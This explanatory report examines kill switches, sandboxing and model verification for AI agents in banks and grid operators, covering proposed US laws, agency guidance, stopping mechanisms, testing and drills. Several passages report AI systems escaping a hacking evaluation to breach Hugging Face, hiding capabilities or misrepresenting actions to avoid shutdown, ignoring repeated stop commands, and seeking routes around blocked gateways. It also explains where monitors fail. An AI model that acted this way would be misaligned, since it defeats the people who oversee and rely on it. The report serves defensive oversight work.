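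The bill would not cover most banks and utilities. A covered company must operate the AI or a system that incorporates it, make it available to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the AI itself must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.

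The grid operator's assistant and the bank's payment agent are both for internal use, and the grid operator sells access to nobody. A bank that offered customers a chatbot built on a leading model would come closer to being covered by the bill, because it would be making the technology available to others, but it would still need to earn half a billion dollars from it. The bill would reach the grid operator only indirectly, if its provider were large enough. It would do even less for the bank, which runs its own copy of the model. The sponsor acknowledges in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, that the bill as written would not affect models that anyone can download.

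The revenue test may miss new models, because the money must come "from such technology" in the preceding year and a new model has no earlier revenue. This is a problem only if "technology" means a specific model rather than the company's large models in general. In that case, even the biggest provider's newest and most capable system could be exempt until the following year. The Secretary could clarify the term, because the bill requires CISA to update the definitions every year. These updates could also bring more companies under the rules without a new vote in Congress.

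Both thresholds measure the supplier's size, not what the AI does. A small specialist firm could sell switching software to every utility in the country and stay exempt. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very expensive models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly on similar grounds, because it covered models based on their cost regardless of whether anyone was using them in a high-risk setting. A later California law on frontier AI has a $500 million revenue threshold and a 15-day reporting deadline, but does not require a kill switch.

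### Would the bill cover the incident that prompted it?

The bill would count four kinds of event as a "covered incident": interference with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, the AI hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. One of the bill's examples of such a scenario is an AI that acts against instructions in a context relating to critical infrastructure.

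The damage threshold is high for a single customer. Even if every payment the bank's agent released were wrong, the agent would need almost 28 hours to send out $100 million. Loss of control has no damage threshold. If the grid assistant kept proposing a type of switching action that the operator had told it to avoid, someone would have to decide whether it was pursuing an unintended goal or had made a mistake. Language models often fail to follow instructions, so a cautious provider might report many trivial failures.

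A covered incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is a problem for the bill's sponsors because the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 began during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach also involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill is aimed at companies that offer their technology to others. On this reading, the breach would not count as a covered incident.

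The opposite reading is also reasonable, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's live systems were not part of one. Once the agent reached them, it had arguably left the test. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI could argue that an evaluation remains a structured test even when the model escapes. OpenAI would probably have the stronger argument under the current wording. Limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment would resolve the ambiguity.

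*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, states that the bill addresses both the Hugging Face breach and the government's June suspension of two Anthropic models over their hacking capabilities. The second example also fits the bill poorly, because a dangerous capability alone is not one of the four kinds of event. The Secretary could have used the bill's emergency power against one of the models only if it had also done something on the list.

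### The argument over government shutdown powers

Supporters make two arguments for the bill, one stronger than the other. The first is that AI companies should have a kill switch. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares control systems to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects companies with good controls to win customers in riskier markets. The second argument is that the government should be able to order the switch's use, under a law written for the purpose. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June.

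A dedicated law would have advantages over that improvised order because it would list the triggers, require a proportionate response, notice to users where practicable and reports to Congress, and provide a route to court. But the bill would leave the government's export powers in place, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could use those powers again. The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, though voters might feel differently about who gets to order a shutdown.

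The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says the catch is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. The concern would apply to any administration, because the same officials would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the response and hear the first appeal before a court became involved. Even if a court later overturned an order, customers could already have been without the service for weeks.

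Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the power would work. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argues that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do the minimum the rules require and stop competing on safety. The bill is open to that criticism because it sets neither a stopping time nor a routine test. The magazine's comparison with commercial drones, which it says American approvals and paperwork held back, is less convincing because H.R. 9917 would not require approval before a release.

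A critic quoted by Computer Weekly raised more practical problems. Stopping an agent does not undo an attack it has already carried out, and nobody can stop an agent they have not noticed. Criminals can run copies that US orders cannot reach. A false alarm could shut down something critical, and a shutdown control at every major AI company would attract anyone who wanted to steal it or fake an order. The bill partly addresses the last point, since Homeland Security would have no direct access to companies' servers and there would be no central control to steal. A forged order would still be dangerous, so any provider subject to the law would need a way to authenticate real ones within minutes.

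Other proposals would place the power elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill on the most advanced AI models, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The secretary could act before any harm happened, whereas H.R. 9917 requires an incident first. Senate negotiators have also discussed involving federal courts when the government wants to block a model it considers unsafe (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Requiring a judge's approval would take longer, but it would ease the worry about leaving the decision to one department.

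The British government refused an amendment that would have created a power to shut down data centres. Such a power could be used to stop the bank's agent, which runs on rented servers and which H.R. 9917 would not cover. But it could also stop every other customer's programs in the same building, including those of hospitals and utilities, so it is a poor first response to one faulty agent.

None of the American proposals is law. H.R. 9917 was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January, it lapses and Lieu would have to reintroduce it. His position will be stronger, because he joins the Democratic leadership of the House in January. But President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI. A compliance manager can reasonably treat the bill as a preview of what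 her provider may one day have to do, and ask to have the useful parts written into the contract now.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a bill that is more relevant to the bank and the grid operator, because it covers organisations that use agents. Its status is less clear. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they were introducing it on 3 September. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, gives the date as 9 September. A week later, WLRN still listed it as not formally introduced. The bill may also appear under "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act", the name one of its corporate supporters uses.

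The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory, to publish standards and guidance on controlling AI agents. These documents would explain how an organisation can keep a continuous inventory of the agents on its systems, verify who built and operates each one, and monitor them in real time. The organisation should also be able to allow, deny or revoke an agent's access and actions at any time.

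Those provisions come closer to all three measures than H.R. 9917 does. The operator's power to revoke access at any time works as a kill switch, and allowing some actions while denying others is a large part of what a sandbox does. The bill also calls for verifiable provenance, so that an organisation can check who made an agent without relying on the vendor's word. This may still leave the agent's model unchecked. The bank could confirm which company built its payment agent without learning whether somebody had replaced the model's weights.

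The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The contractor rule could cover many banks and utilities, because they do business with the government. A utility that powers a military base, for example, would need to check whether its contract made it subject to the rule.

Some companies backing the bill could profit from it. Infoblox, which sells services for managing internet domain names, praised the bill for favouring standards built on the domain name system. That does not make such standards a bad idea, but operators should look at what NIST produces before buying a product marketed as compliant.

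### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

The fullest practical advice comes from the May 2026 guidance by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The guidance doesn't use the term "kill switch", but several passages cover stopping an AI agent.

The guidance recommends that developers build in points where people can watch an agent and interrupt it during a task. When a case is uncertain, the agent should stop by default and pass it to a human reviewer. For example, if two different corrections would make an account number valid, a bank's agent should leave the payment for a clerk. Monitoring software should pause an agent that behaves unusually, and preset rules should reduce its permissions automatically. The guidance also recommends a way to return to an earlier version known to work, and regular tests of the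 procedures for containing a compromised agent.

The advice that an agent should stop when in doubt conflicts with the advice that it should keep working in part when one of its functions fails. The grid operator has to decide which rule applies to which function. The assistant could keep forecasting load after losing its map of open and closed switches, but it should stop proposing switching actions, because it would no longer have information about which lines were live.

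The advice on confinement is stronger. Operators should separate high-risk agents from other systems, give each agent only the access it needs, and replace permanent passwords with credentials that expire when the job is done. The agencies recommend sandboxes for testing agents before release, limiting what they can do early in deployment, and building the system's infrastructure. Agents should not be able to write to their own logs or change their own permissions. The agencies justify this caution by noting that some AI systems have hidden their capabilities or misrepresented their actions to avoid being shut down or constrained.

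One of its examples shows how a sandbox can fail even when the permissions looked right at the start. A company uses an agent to sort customer support requests and connects it to another firm's scheduling tool. The system checks permissions only at start-up and stores the result. An attacker later takes over the scheduling tool, and the agent keeps using the old approval to reach account functions that should have required a new check each time. The agents are not isolated from one another, so the attacker then reaches those that handle billing and refunds. At the bank, the tool gateway should therefore check every payment release when the agent requests it.

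The guidance recommends using only software components from trusted sources, keeping a register of them, and restricting agents to approved versions of approved tools. It says buyers should ask for a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, and agents should provide cryptographic attestation that they are running the expected, unmodified code. This attestation is close to a signed model but does not cover the model's weights, which are stored separately from the code that runs the model. An agent could therefore pass the check after an attacker had swapped its weights. An operator following the guidance should ask for verification of both the code and the weights.

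The guidance divides its advice among developers, vendors and operators. The advice on isolation and safe defaults is for the vendors and operators who deploy agents. The advice on points where a human can interrupt an agent is mainly for developers, who have to design them into the product. A grid operator that considers interruption only after buying an assistant may find that the product has no such points and that only the vendor can add them.

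### AI next to control systems

The guidance refers readers who run industrial equipment to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the agency and its foreign partners published in December 2025 for owners of critical infrastructure. Under these principles, operators should understand the AI they are adding, decide whether a particular use justifies the risk, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways for the system to fail safely.

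Under the principles, language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology, because their output is unpredictable and hard to explain. The grid assistant's design is consistent with this advice only while its human controllers check proposals before approving them.

The principles favour confining the AI by sending it data from the control network, rather than giving it a lasting connection into that network. The assistant can then receive measurements of load and line temperature without any route back to a switch. To stop the AI safely, operators should plan for it to fail without interrupting essential operations. The grid operator needs a way to forecast load without the assistant, and controllers who still know how to use that method. The principles also call for operators to press suppliers for information about the AI in their products, but do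 not mention a kill switch or signed model weights.

### Whether any text requires all three

No law, bill or guidance described here requires AI in essential services to have all three safeguards: a kill switch, a sandbox and a signed model. The NERC standards come closest among the binding texts, but they apply to grid control systems and the software on them. The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest among the bills.

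| Text | Status in late 2026 | Who it is for | Stopping | Confining | Checking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, but high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Providers and operators of high-risk AI | Stop button and safe state | Nothing specific | Protection against tampering |
| NERC standards | Binding | Grid companies in the US and much of Canada | Cut vendors' remote connections | Block network traffic by default | Verify source and integrity of new software |
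| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Largest providers | Four shutdown capabilities | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed in September | Federal agencies and contractors; voluntary for others | Revoke an agent's access | Allow or deny actions | Provenance of agents |
| Five Eyes guidance | Advice | Developers, vendors and operators | Interruption and automatic pauses | Isolation and sandboxing | Trusted sources and attested code |
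| CISA principles | Advice | Owners of industrial systems | Safe failure | No lasting route into the control network | Information from suppliers |

A single rule that placed all three duties on the operator would not work for every deployment. The bank has the model's files and could carry out all three itself. The grid operator can cut off the assistant and limit its access, but only the provider can check the weights before loading them. A workable rule would have to require whoever holds the weights to check them and send the operator proof. Until such a rule exists, the grid operator has to get that proof through its contract.

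## Designing a kill switch

The bank could stop its payment agent in at least six places, from the agent's own program to the power supply of the data centre. Stopping it in only one place leaves something running, so a good design combines two or three.

| Stopping point | What it stops | What it leaves running | Who can use it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's process | The loop that reads payments and calls tools | Payments already released; copies that start elsewhere | Bank's on-call engineers | Up to 30 seconds on common default settings |
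| Tool gateway | Every action that passes through it | The model, and any route around the gateway | Payments staff or engineers | At the next request |
| Credentials | Access to systems that recheck them | Sessions that other systems have already opened | Bank's identity team | Seconds to an hour |
| Network links | Traffic to the model or the payment system | The agent's program and its unfinished tasks | Bank's network team | Seconds |
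| Inference service | New output from the model | Tool calls that the runtime has already received | Bank for its own copy, provider for a hosted model | Seconds to minutes |
| Power | Everything on those machines | Backup copies in other places | Cloud host | Minutes |

Ending the agent's process can be slow. Many companies run such programs on Kubernetes, open-source software that spreads programs across a group of servers. Kubernetes first signals a program to finish its work, and by default it waits 30 seconds before forcing the program to quit (Raveendran, 2024). The payment agent could release 15 more payments in that time, worth $30,000. An engineer can force the deletion, but according to Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods*, Kubernetes then removes the program from its list of programs without confirming that it has ended, and it may keep running indefinitely. Kubernetes can also replace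 a program that ends, so the engineer also has to set the number of copies to zero.

The tool gateway is usually the best place to start. It acts on the agent's next request, which at 30 payments a minute comes within about two seconds, and it can refuse payment releases while staff watch what the agent tries to do. But closing the gateway doesn't block any direct login to the payment system that a developer gave the agent to get round a fault. An agent whose requests keep being refused may also look for another way to finish its task, so the bank should not leave it running for long.

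Withdrawing the agent's credentials blocks routes around the gateway, but sometimes only after a long delay. Software is often identified by a token, a digital pass that expires after a set time. Tokens from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, last one hour by default, and an application may go on accepting one until it expires, even after an administrator has revoked access. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that the receiving system checks the token's signature, expiry time and permissions without contacting Entra, so it doesn't detect the change. In an hour, the payment agent can send $3.6 million. A newer mechanism passes on revocations in near real time, but it works only with applications that support it, and Microsoft warns that it can take up to 15 minutes, long enough for the agent to send $900,000.

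Amazon's cloud service, AWS, checks permissions every time a program uses its credentials, so a bank can stop an agent by removing its permissions, without waiting for the credentials to expire. The change can take a few minutes to take effect, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. AWS also has a button that cancels all current sessions of a role, a set of permissions that several people or programs can share. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* says the button locks out everyone using the role and blocks sessions that begin up to about 30 seconds later. Sessions that begin after that work normally, so the bank has to stop the agent's runtime from requesting new ones, or the agent will be running again within a minute. The agent also needs its own role, or stopping it will stop other systems too.

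Cutting network links takes seconds and does not depend on the agent's program. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that operators should also be able to cut an agent's link to its model. However, the program keeps running after the cut and may resume its unfinished tasks when the connection returns.

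Stopping inference prevents new output, but the runtime can still carry out the last request it received. The bank can switch off its own copy of the model. The grid operator can cancel its software's key to the hosted model or rely on the provider's controls, which may have gaps. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions and can block a conversation, but only if the customer's software uses certain features for carrying context from one step to the next. Without them, the customer can receive an alert, but the conversation continues. One of OpenAI's interfaces has no such monitoring. The review runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor flags it. OpenAI tells customers to check their own systems even when an alert records a successful block, because the record does not confirm that the agent has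 stopped.

Cutting the power is the worst of the six options for stopping a single faulty agent. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out that banks build important systems to survive the loss of a data centre. Traffic may therefore move to another region, and backup copies may start there. The agent could then keep running while every other program in the building goes down.

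A sensible order for the bank would be to close the gateway, withdraw the credentials and then end the process. Ending the process first would erase the runtime's memory, which investigators may need.

### Choosing the safe state

The bank also has to decide in advance what happens to the agent's unfinished work. The safe state for a payment agent is a held queue, where the gateway refuses new releases and unsent payments stay where they are. If the bank returned them all to customers, one fault would cause thousands of missed wage and supplier payments, while releasing them with the agent's latest corrections would send out the errors that caused the stop.

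When the kill switch stops the agent, some payments will be half finished. The agent may have changed an account number but not yet released the payment. If a clerk later finds the payment in the queue and assumes the number came from the customer, the clerk will release it with the agent's mistake. The bank should restore the original details or mark every field the agent changed.

Holding the queue is safe only for a while, because it grows by 1,800 payments an hour and some of those will be wages due that day. The bank therefore needs a time limit, after which clerks start processing the urgent payments by hand.

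For grid control, the general rule is to keep the last safe setting and hand over to staff. The grid operator's assistant cannot move a switch, so stopping it leaves the network as it is. Its open proposals should disappear from the screen, but its last forecast should remain, labelled with its age.

The last setting is not always safe. Suppose the assistant proposes four switching actions to move load from one line to another, and the assistant stops after the controller has carried out two. The network is then left in an arrangement that was meant to be temporary, perhaps with one line carrying more power than it can bear for long. Before a sequence begins, the controller should be able to see which steps are safe to pause at and how to get back to one of them.

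### Keeping the AI out of the stop path

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried to stop an agent by sending it messages. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program, on her own small computer. She had asked it to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation, and it lost her instruction in the process.

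The agent began deleting email in bulk. In the messages Willison (2026) reproduced, its user asked at 6:00 what it was doing, told it at 6:01 not to do that, and told it to stop at 6:02 and 6:03. The agent kept deleting email. She ran to the computer and, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), had to end the program there.

Her messages reached the agent as more text for the model to interpret, and nothing forced the runtime to act on them. In the same three minutes, the bank's agent would have released 90 payments totaling $180,000. A stop command should go to a program that carries it out regardless of the model's output.

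*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) simulated 36 attempts to push through an improper financial action, using tricks such as a substituted recipient or an expired authority. All 36 succeeded when the agent could act directly, and 20 succeeded when the software coordinating the agent did the checking. None succeeded when a separate program had to issue a single-use permission for each exact action. All three designs let through the eight legitimate actions. Gong and colleagues used no live language model and designed the separate program to catch these kinds of attack, so the results don't show how well it would work in a real bank. They do support putting the power to act, and therefore the power to stop, outside the agent.

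The kill switch also needs its own credentials. If the agent's account can change the gateway's settings, an attacker who takes over the agent can reopen the gateway. If the on-call engineer's control panel uses the same AWS role as the agent, cancelling that role's sessions will lock the engineer out halfway through the stop. The bank should keep a separate account for the switch and a separate network route to it, and both should still work when the ordinary login service is down.

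The designer must also decide what the gateway does if it loses contact with the switch. Gong and colleagues recommend that a financial system "fail closed", or refuse to act, when it cannot verify something such as the agent's authority. For example, the gateway could stay open only while it receives a signal from the switch every few seconds. A broken cable would then stop the agent instead of disabling the switch. Gong and colleagues also recommend that the bank define the manual route before an outage, so that nobody has to improvise one.

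AI can still help detect trouble. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first one carries them out. It is reasonable to let such a monitor stop the payment agent, but it should not be able to cancel a stop that a person or a simpler check has ordered, because text that misleads one model may mislead the other.

### Calculating the exposure

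The money at risk depends on how fast the agent works, how long it takes to stop and how much is already on its way:

exposure = value per minute × time to stop + value in flight

Each payment the agent releases spends about 100 seconds in the bank's payment system before it leaves the bank. At 30 payments a minute, the system holds about 50 payments at any moment, worth $100,000 in total. In this example, the clock starts when the first wrong payment leaves the bank, because starting it when the agent releases that payment would count the payments in the system twice.

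Suppose staff stop the agent by hand. They take five minutes to notice the fault, two to decide and one to close the gateway. Eight minutes at $60,000 a minute is $480,000, and the payments in flight bring the exposure to $580,000. A faster gateway would hardly help, because closing it takes only one of the eight minutes.

An automatic stop removes the wait for a decision. If a monitor detects the fault in 60 seconds and the gateway closes in another ten, the exposure is $70,000 plus the $100,000 in flight, or $170,000, most of which is now in flight. If the bank can hold and recall released payments during their 100 seconds in the payment system, the exposure falls to $70,000.

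A longer hold would reduce it further. If every payment waited three minutes, the first wrong one would still be inside the bank when the gateway closed, so in principle no money would get out. Most of these payments have already waited for repair and could wait a little longer, but a service that promises delivery within seconds could not use such a hold. The agent must not be able to shorten the hold, and staff need a command that recalls the whole queue at once.

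These figures are upper limits, because they assume that every payment is wrong and that nobody returns the money. The formula is a poor guide for the grid operator, because one switching action can do more harm than a hundred others combined, and an average per minute would hide that.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A software fault cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a technician who installed new trading code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function, unused since 2003, which the new orders activated. The function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but programmers had moved the counter it relied on and never retested the function. It turned 212 customer orders into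 millions, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, so staff had to remember it.

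Technology staff then looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. One of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some strategies, triggered by losses, but the system that sent out the orders had nothing similar. The case was the first that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

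The payment agent needs two of the controls that Knight lacked. The first is a comparison of the number of releases with the number of failed payments. Each failed payment should lead to at most one release, so if there are more releases than failed payments, something is wrong, whatever the cause. This would miss an agent that releases every payment once but to the wrong account, so a separate check is needed that the recipient's name matches the account. The second control is an instruction to stop the agent before looking for the cause.

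### Steps, triggers and people

A full stop is too drastic a response to a weak warning. The Australian guidance recommends rolling back an agent's autonomy and access after failures, and the bank could do this in four steps.

| Step | What changes | Example of a trigger | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Five payments a minute instead of 30 | An unusual mix of amounts or receiving banks | Automatic monitor, any clerk |
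| Restrict | The agent prepares corrections and clerks release them | Twice the normal share of payments bounce back | Automatic monitor, any clerk |
| Suspend | The gateway refuses all releases, and staff can inspect the agent | Releases outnumber failed payments | Automatic monitor, anyone on the payments shift |
| Stop | The bank also withdraws credentials and ends the process | The agent tries to reach a forbidden system, or suspension fails | Automatic monitor, shift leader, on-call engineer |

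Slowing the agent to five payments a minute would give the bank time to find out whether the warning was real, although failed payments would start to pile up. At that speed, $10,000 leaves the bank each minute and only about eight payments are in flight. If a fault began then, even the eight-minute manual stop would expose a little under $100,000.

A trigger should be a number that a simple program can check against a limit agreed beforehand. If the trigger is "suspicious behaviour", someone has to interpret it during the incident. At Knight, people saw the position growing but still had to work out what it meant. The bank can set its limits from a few weeks of normal operation, with separate values for paydays and the end of the month, when traffic differs.

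The bank should keep a list of the people who can order each step, with names, deputies and telephone numbers for every shift. These people must be able to act without asking anyone. At $60,000 a minute, a ten-minute search for a manager with authority costs up to $600,000. The bank should also promise in writing not to punish anyone for a stop ordered in good faith, or staff will wait until they are certain.

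Restarting a system should be harder than stopping it. An opinion article in Gulf News points out that technical teams know how to disconnect a system, while business and risk teams understand what the interruption affects. The bank could therefore require one person from each side to approve a restart, after they have accounted for every payment in progress and unfinished correction. The EU's trading rules also leave the restart to a designated person.

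The same article describes OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts. Responders should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The rule rightly makes pausing the default when responders are unsure. But in 30 minutes the bank's agent could release 900 payments, worth $1.8 million, so the bank should suspend the agent at once and use the half-hour to investigate.

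The controller on duty needs no special authority to ignore the assistant. The grid operator should also let that controller hide the assistant's proposals from every screen, so that a colleague at another desk does not act on one. If the hosted model seems to be at fault, someone has to tell the provider, but the controller should be able to take the assistant out of use without waiting for an answer.

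### The cost of false alarms

An automatic trigger will sometimes stop a healthy agent. Suppose a monitor checks the payment agent once a minute and wrongly reports a fault in one check out of a thousand. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the monitor would suspend the agent more than 500 times a year. If each false alarm cost $5,000 in overtime and compensation for late payments, the total would be about $2.6 million a year.

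The automatic stop reduces the exposure from each real fault by $410,000, from $580,000 to $170,000. If all of that exposure turned into actual losses, the bank would need more than six real faults a year to justify the false alarms. If only a tenth did, it would need more than 60, and a bank should not be using an agent that fails that often.

Requiring two signals before a suspension would make false suspensions much rarer. If two monitors each gave a false alarm once in a thousand checks, independently of each other, they would both be wrong at once about every two years. In practice their errors are related, since an unusually busy payday might set off both. Waiting for a second signal also lets a real fault run longer. The bank should therefore slow the agent after one weak signal and suspend it immediately only for signs that are hard to explain innocently, such as more releases than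 failed payments.

Frequent false alarms also make staff slow to believe the next one, and someone may quietly raise the limit until the alarms stop. The bank should record who changes a trigger and why, and require a second person to approve any change that makes a stop less likely.

Some stops are harder to reverse than others. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitor can flag legitimate activity, and its interface has no general way to resume a blocked conversation. A customer may have to work out which actions the agent had already completed and then start the task again. The bank can resume a suspended agent much more easily if it keeps the queue and the agent's records intact, which is another reason to suspend an agent before stopping it completely.

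The balance is different for the grid operator. A controller reviews every switching proposal, so a bad one does harm only if the controller fails to catch it. A false alarm during a storm, however, removes the forecast when the control room most needs it. A weak warning should therefore remove the switching proposals but leave the forecast on the screen, unless the warning concerns the forecast itself.

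## Testing the kill switch and running without the AI

A kill switch can break without anyone noticing. If a network engineer changes the address of a bank's tool gateway, the stop button on the payments desk may still light up but do nothing. The payment agent would carry on as normal, so the fault would stay hidden until somebody needed the switch. Factories have the same problem with emergency valves that stick open. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses the term "undetected" for dangerous failures that automatic checks do not reveal. Operators can find these failures by setting off the stop deliberately, in conditions close to a real emergency.

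### Running a drill

The bank should write down what counts as a pass before it starts the test. *Proof testing*, a post on a forum for instrumentation engineers, recommends clear pass and fail criteria, tests in the conditions expected in a real shutdown, and end-to-end runs at suitable intervals. For the payment agent, an end-to-end run goes from the first wrong payment to a clerk working through the queue of held payments, because pressing the button and watching the gateway close would test only the middle of that process.

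The first drill belongs in a copy of the system, with a simulator in place of the payment network. The bank replays failed payments from a recent payday at the full 30 a minute. The load matters because some faults appear only at full scale, as when Summer Yue's email agent worked for weeks in a test inbox and then went wrong in her much larger real one. After a pass in the copy, the bank repeats the drill on the live system at a quiet hour, using test payments to accounts that it owns. Each drill has six steps:

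1. A tester introduces a fault, such as releasing some payments twice, and notes when the first wrong release happens.
2. An observer records when the alarm sounds, when a person or the monitor orders the stop, and when the payment system accepts its last release from the agent. These times give the time to stop and show how much of it went on detection, decision and execution.
3. Testers count the payments accepted after the gateway closed. They use the payment system's own records, because the gateway's log would miss a release that went around it.
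4. Engineers look for copies of the agent on every server and in the backup region, and for scheduled jobs that could restart it or act in its place. They retry the agent's old credentials for at least an hour, since some tokens last that long, and keep watching for a day so that the nightly jobs have run.
5. Payments staff confirm the safe state. They must be able to account for every payment as sent, recalled or held, and every field the agent changed in a held payment must be marked or back to its original value.
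6. Clerks start processing the urgent payments by hand.

A first drill might produce these invented results:

| Measurement | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong release to alarm | 60 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Alarm to closed gateway | 10 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Payments accepted after the gateway closed | None | 2 |
| Copies of the agent running ten minutes later | None | None |
| Old credentials still working after 15 minutes | None | 1 |
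| Payments unaccounted for | None | None |

The bank would fail this drill even though the gateway closed faster than required. The two late payments and the working credential could have the same cause, such as a scheduled job that resends releases after a timeout, using a login that somebody copied from the agent. The two payments total only $4,000, but the same job might resend hundreds during a network fault.

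If staff know when a drill will happen, they will be watching their screens, and the bank will learn little about how quickly they detect a fault or decide to act. Some drills should therefore be unannounced, except to one senior person who can call the drill off if a real emergency begins.

The grid operator can use its training simulator to stop the assistant after two of four switching actions and see whether the controller gets the network back to a safe arrangement, because it cannot experiment with switches on a live network. In the real control room, it can cut the link to the provider on a calm day. The assistant's proposals should disappear from every desk, the last forecast should stay on the screen with its age shown, and the controller should be able to produce the next forecast without the assistant.

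### What a run of successes proves

A kill switch that fails one time in ten has a 12% chance of passing 20 drills in a row, so a perfect record over 20 drills doesn't rule out a failure rate that high.

If a kill switch fails with probability *p* in each test, the chance that it passes *n* comparable tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, or about 3/*n*. So 59 tests without a failure support the claim that the switch fails less than 5% of the time, and 299 support a claim of less than 1%.

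At four drills a year, the bank would need almost 15 years to reach 59. Nightly automated tests would reach 59 in two months and 299 in ten. If one test failed, the bank would need 93 tests, including the failed one, to support "below 5%". If engineers then repaired the switch, the earlier successes would be weaker evidence because they came from a different version of the switch.

"Comparable" is the difficult condition to meet. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter on the reliability of safety software, explains that this kind of calculation needs independent trials and a constant probability of failure. Software usually does the same thing with the same input, so if the bank runs the same test payment at 3 a.m. for 299 nights, it has nearly repeated one test 299 times. The results would provide little evidence about a payday afternoon. The bank should vary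 the load, the type of fault and the staff on duty, and should not combine results from before and after a major update.

### How often to test

Industrial safety engineers have a formula for faults that arise between tests. It comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2

The formula divides by two because a fault can appear at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Suppose the bank's switch develops 0.2 hidden faults a year, or one every five years. With yearly tests, the switch would be broken in about one emergency in ten (0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.10). Quarterly tests reduce this to one in forty (0.025).

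The lowest safety level in the 61508 Association's (2024) table runs from 0.01 up to, but not including, 0.1. Quarterly tests would put the switch inside that range and yearly tests at its edge. The number alone would not justify claiming the level, since the standard also has requirements for how engineers design and build the system.

HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* limits the formula to small probabilities, quick repairs and systems needed no more than once a year. An automatic monitor with frequent false alarms would suspend the agent far more often than that. But each false alarm shows whether the gateway closes, so the bank should record it as a partial test.

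Partial tests help only up to a point. In an illustrative example from the HSE appendix, a valve that gets a full test every four years has a failure probability of 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months cuts this to 0.015. But even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because the faults they miss can still go undetected for up to four years, until the next full test. A nightly check that the bank's gateway closes has the same weakness if nobody tests the credentials or looks for copies.

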